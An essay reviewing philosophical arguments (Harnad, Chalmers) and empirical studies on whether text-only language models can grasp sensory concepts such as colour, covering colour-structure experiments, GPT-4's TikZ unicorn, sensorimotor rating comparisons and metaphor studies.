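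In *Language Writ Large*, a dialogue with GPT-4, Harnad (2024) admits that what the model can do surprises him, but he still denies that it understands. He thinks it depends on people who have connected their own words to the world and whose writing reflects those connections. He also distinguishes lacking this connection from lacking feeling. A robot that could do everything people do with words and objects would have grounded its words, but how or why it felt anything when it understood a sentence would remain a mystery.

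### Thinking without senses

The Australian philosopher David Chalmers accepts that senses matter for some thoughts but not for all. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, states the argument from grounding like this:

1. Language models lack sensory capacities.
2. Genuine thought requires sensory capacities.
3. So language models lack genuine thought.

Chalmers notes that someone could reject the first premise by counting text input as a sense, but he mainly disputes the second. He asks us to conceive of a being that has never had any senses or mental images. It thinks only about arithmetic, judging that one plus one is two and eventually proving that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Nothing in this description seems contradictory, and Chalmers holds that if we can conceive of something, it is possible unless we find a specific obstacle.

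Chalmers then looks for obstacles. One would be that every concept is partly made of sensory experience, as Hume thought. Chalmers finds this plausible for the concept of red but not for two. Even if it were true of all human concepts, it might not be true of other thinkers' concepts. Another obstacle would be that every concept depends on contact with the thing it is about. This is plausible for water, but a solitary thinker does not seem to need contact with anything outside itself to think that two plus two is four.

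Chalmers thinks such a being could have concepts beyond arithmetic, such as self, cause, part and law, and use them to form hypotheses about the outside world. For example, it could suppose that something causes its thoughts, or that there are three quantities related by a certain equation. If it could also exchange written messages, it could think about Barack Obama, because the name would have reached it through a chain of people starting with those who had met him. Most people think about Bismarck in much the same way.

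A text-only language model's thoughts about the physical world would be mainly about structure, meaning how things are related rather than what they are like. It could know that red is closer to orange than to blue, that ripe tomatoes are red and that people stop at red lights. But Chalmers thinks it would have only a partial concept of red, like Mary's before she left her room. The same would be true of its concepts of pain, loudness, dancing and arguably space.

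The step from what we can conceive to what is possible is the weakest part of this argument. Kripke, for example, argued that people who thought they could conceive of unicorns had not described a definite possibility. Chalmers admits that his arguments are far from conclusive and that somebody might discover a hidden link between thinking and sensing. He also thinks a human born with no senses would very likely never learn to think. He claims only that a lack of senses is not enough to rule out thinking in a language model. Even if a thinker without senses is possible, it does not follow that any language model is one.

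### Colours arranged by text

If Chalmers is right about structure, a text-only model should be able to learn how colours are related without seeing any. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, tested this on the early models BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They used data from 51 people who had named 330 colour samples. Each sample has coordinates for lightness, position between red and green, and position between blue and yellow. The further apart two samples are in this space, the more different they look.

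For each pair of the 18 most common colour words, Abdou and colleagues measured how similar a model's two vectors (its lists of numbers for the words) were, and how close the two colours were in the perceptual space. They then calculated τ, a correlation between these two rankings of the pairs:

τ = (agreements − disagreements) / all comparisons

The highest value for BERT was 0.26, when the colour words appeared in ordinary sentences. Leaving ties aside, this means that BERT matched human perception on which of two pairs of colours was more alike in about 63% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. When Abdou and colleagues shuffled the colours, no significant relationship remained. In both the model's arrangement and the perceptual one, violet was near purple and lavender and far from olive and grey.

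The models had learned something about how colours are related, but not very much. Chalmers cites this study, among others, for the claim that a text-only model arranges colours almost exactly as a model trained on images does. The study does not support that claim, because the agreement was 63% and Abdou and colleagues compared the models with human perception, not with models trained on images.

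They also found that a simple formula could predict a sample's coordinates from BERT's lists of numbers. This is weaker evidence, because counts of neighbouring words did nearly as well, and the same 18 words described both the samples used to fit the formula and those used to test it. Colour words that often occur in fixed combinations, like "red" in "red tape", tended to match perception less well. Such phrases are misleading about colour, as talk of white elephants is.

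In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether a model could connect such an arrangement to something outside language. They showed models a few examples of what a word like "left" means in a small grid of typed characters, then tested related words such as "right". They represented colours by the numerical codes computers use to display them. Smaller models struggled, but the largest, a version of GPT-3, could handle some words that were not in the examples. Web pages often list colour codes next to colour names, so the model might have remembered some of them. To check for this, they also rotated the whole arrangement, which kept the relations between the words but changed what each one stood for.

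Knowing how colours are related is not enough to know what any of them looks like. If you know the distances between all the towns in a country, you can draw a map, but the map's mirror image will fit those distances equally well. A model that knew the exact distance between every two colours would have the same problem. It could learn from a few examples which colour code goes with "red", but the code would only give it another position in an arrangement of colours.

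### GPT-4's unicorn

In 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* that they had asked an early version of GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams. A TikZ drawing is a list of instructions, such as one to put an ellipse of a certain size at certain coordinates. GPT-4 wrote code that produced a crude but recognizable unicorn. The researchers repeated the request over a month, while OpenAI was still developing the model, and the drawings became more sophisticated.

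GPT-4 could have copied the drawing from code it had read. Bubeck and colleagues therefore changed the code, removed the part that drew the horn, and asked GPT-4 to put the horn back. It added a horn in the right place, which required it to work out which shape was the head and where its top was. If the head is a circle of radius 1 centred at (3, 4), for instance, the horn should start near (3, 5).

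Copying a whole drawing would not explain this, though GPT-4 may have relied on patterns that many drawings of animals share. Nobody outside OpenAI could search its training data for similar code, so it is impossible to say how much of the unicorn came from compositional generalization and how much from memory.

It is also unclear whether GPT-4 had learned only from text. Bubeck and colleagues stressed that their version did not handle images. But OpenAI announced GPT-4 that March as a model that accepts images, and has never published what it trained the different versions on. The same doubt applies to GPT-4's estimates of how many colours objects have.

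The general result holds for other models too. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which text-trained models wrote code for two- and three-dimensional scenes. In one of these studies, from 2024, a vision system trained on the resulting pictures worked on real photographs.

Bubeck and colleagues wrote that GPT-4 could "see", in quotation marks. They tested whether it could understand by inference where things are. A person born blind could restore the unicorn's horn from the same list of coordinates, much as people can calculate the angles of Descartes's thousand-sided figure without picturing it.

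### What text-only models recover and miss

The most detailed comparison of models with people is *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used existing ratings of about 4,400 English words by thousands of people. Some ratings measured qualities such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is, or how easy it is to imagine. Others measured how much people experience it through each of six senses, or through actions with each of five parts of the body. The researchers then asked four models from 2023 and early 2024 the same questions.

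People do not agree perfectly with each other, so the fairest test is whether a model agrees with a person roughly as well as another person does. The table gives the number of features on which each model passed this test.

| Model | Training | General features (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Actions (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | Text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |
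| GPT-4 | Text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |

Neither text-only model met the standard for any sense or any part of the body. In an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5's ratings of how good or bad things are correlated at about 0.9 with people's average ratings. The correlation was only 0.27 for how much people experience things by sight, and 0.38 for how much they experience them with their feet and legs.

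Xu and colleagues suggest that models do worst on actions either because people rarely describe them or because knowledge of them depends more on having a body. The first explanation is similar to the finding that people seldom mention an ordinary elephant's colour. They also rarely write that they used their legs to climb the stairs.

GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5, with the correlation for sight rising from 0.27 to 0.76. It also improved most on the features that people's ratings tie most closely to sight, such as how easy a thing is to imagine. Xu and colleagues think that training on images was a major reason. However, Gemini was also trained on images and did not meet the standard for any of the senses. GPT-3.5 had also done so poorly on visual features that there was more room for improvement on them. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, released in late 2024, performed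 about as well as GPT-4. They take this to support their conclusion that models struggle with the senses, but DeepSeek-V3 was trained on text and not images. If it matched GPT-4, better training on text may achieve much of what they attribute to images.

The wording of the questions also limits what the results can show. When Xu and colleagues asked how much the model itself experienced something through the senses, they got the reply that it had no body, so they asked how much human beings experience it. Speed and colleagues had likewise asked blind people about people in general. A good score is therefore evidence that a model can report how people experience flowers, but not that it has experienced them itself.

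Qiu (2025) draws a more favourable conclusion about text, reporting that human-like concepts can emerge from predicting language alone and that they match both people's judgements and patterns of brain activity. This result is compatible with the less favourable one if text conveys how concepts are related better than it conveys how people perceive and handle things.

A model may also know about human experience without drawing on it the way people do. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports two experiments in which 21 models listed properties of concepts, as people had done in earlier studies. The models differed greatly from people in how their answers tied abstract concepts to experience, but they could give much more human-like answers when a question asked about these connections directly. The 21 included some of the most advanced models, so newer training has not removed the difference.

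### Colour metaphors

Metaphors are a good test of whether a person or model can apply what they know about colour in an unfamiliar setting. The Cognitive Science Society's *Color Metaphors, Language Models, and Embodied Minds* describes a study in which Ethan Nadler, Douglas Guilbeault and colleagues compared adults with normal colour vision, colour-blind adults, painters and ChatGPT. All four chose colours for abstract words and explained familiar metaphors, such as being on red alert, and unfamiliar ones, such as "a very pink party".

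People with and without normal colour vision made very similar choices. The researchers conclude that people don't strictly need to see colour to understand language about it. The studies of people born blind are stronger evidence for this, because most colour-blind people can still see blue and yellow.

ChatGPT's choices were consistent too, but it often did badly at explaining them, interpreting a new metaphor or reversing its own associations. People frequently explained metaphors by referring to their experience of colours, and painters gave the richest descriptions. This suggests that working with colours helps people say more about them, although people who notice colours may also be more likely to become painters.

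The model's failures are harder to interpret. Reversing an association takes reasoning, and a model could fail at it for reasons unrelated to never having seen pink. A better model might succeed without seeing anything, by learning from text that people associate pink with sweets, softness and young girls, and working out what a very pink party would be like. People born blind can learn the associations of red in the same way.

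### How much text helps a model to see

Han and colleagues measured what a model learns from text before it sees images. They trained models on text, connected each one to a system that turns pictures into numbers, and then trained the combination on a limited set of pictures with captions and questions. By keeping the later steps the same and changing only the text, they could tell how the text affected a model's ability to answer questions about pictures.

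More text generally produced better answers, but some kinds of text were more useful than descriptions of how things look. A small amount of visual description was important, but adding more soon stopped helping. Text that involves reasoning, such as computer code and mathematics, kept helping until it made up about three quarters of the total. The best mixture in one set of tests had about 60% reasoning and 15% visual description, but the differences were small, with average scores between 30.7% and 32.7% across the 30 mixtures.

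Text helped most when the model had to reason about a picture, for example by comparing positions or counting. Reading small print and identifying objects depended more on the part of the model that processes images and on training with pictures. This is close to what we would expect from Chalmers's account, since reasoning about a picture relies on relations that text can convey.

Han and colleagues also found that some questions about pictures can be answered without seeing them. When they gave two models an extra round of training on the questions without the pictures, the models' average scores rose by about one percentage point, even after the usual training with pictures. Several leading models of 2025 answered questions about pictures that nobody had attached; Claude Opus 4.1, for example, described a street with buildings and trees. A confident description of a scene is therefore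 poor evidence that a model has processed an image of it, and a correct answer may come from knowing what pictures usually contain.

### Why newer models do not settle the question

The leading models now train on images as well as text, and often on sound. If one of them represents scarlet as closer to orange than to blue, it may have learned this from text, images or both. Han and colleagues point out that it is hard to identify what came from language alone when a model learns from text and images together. They could separate the two only because they trained their models on language first.

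Researchers could train two similar models, one with images and one without. Chalmers expects that if the text-only model received all the same information in words, the two would do about equally well on written questions. He notes that GPT-4 scored about the same on many exams with and without its ability to process images. But a text describing everything in a photograph would depend on a person or camera having recorded the scene. A model trained on such text would be even less like Harnad's learner with the Chinese dictionary, whose only information about the world is how words define each other.

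This comparison raises a puzzle that Chalmers leaves open. An image file is a list of numbers, and a person could type the same numbers into a text-only model. If a model can have a full concept of red at all, why should it matter how the numbers arrive? Perhaps neither model can have sensory concepts, perhaps both can, or perhaps only the model with images can, because it uses the numbers differently. Chalmers leans towards thinking that both can, because a model that handles the typed numbers well enough is in a way sensing. One could just as easily conclude that neither model senses anything.

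None of the experiments helps decide between these answers, because they all test what a model can infer, say or draw. Chalmers (2023), in the debate slides *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, distinguishes behaving as if one understands from experiencing as if one understands. He thinks current models may do the first without the second.

A model's own account would not help much either. Barry could tell Sacks that stereo vision was different from what she had imagined, and people have reason to believe her. But a language model has read many accounts like hers, so if its developers gave it a camera and it reported being amazed by the colour red, it might only be repeating what people say when they see something for the first time.
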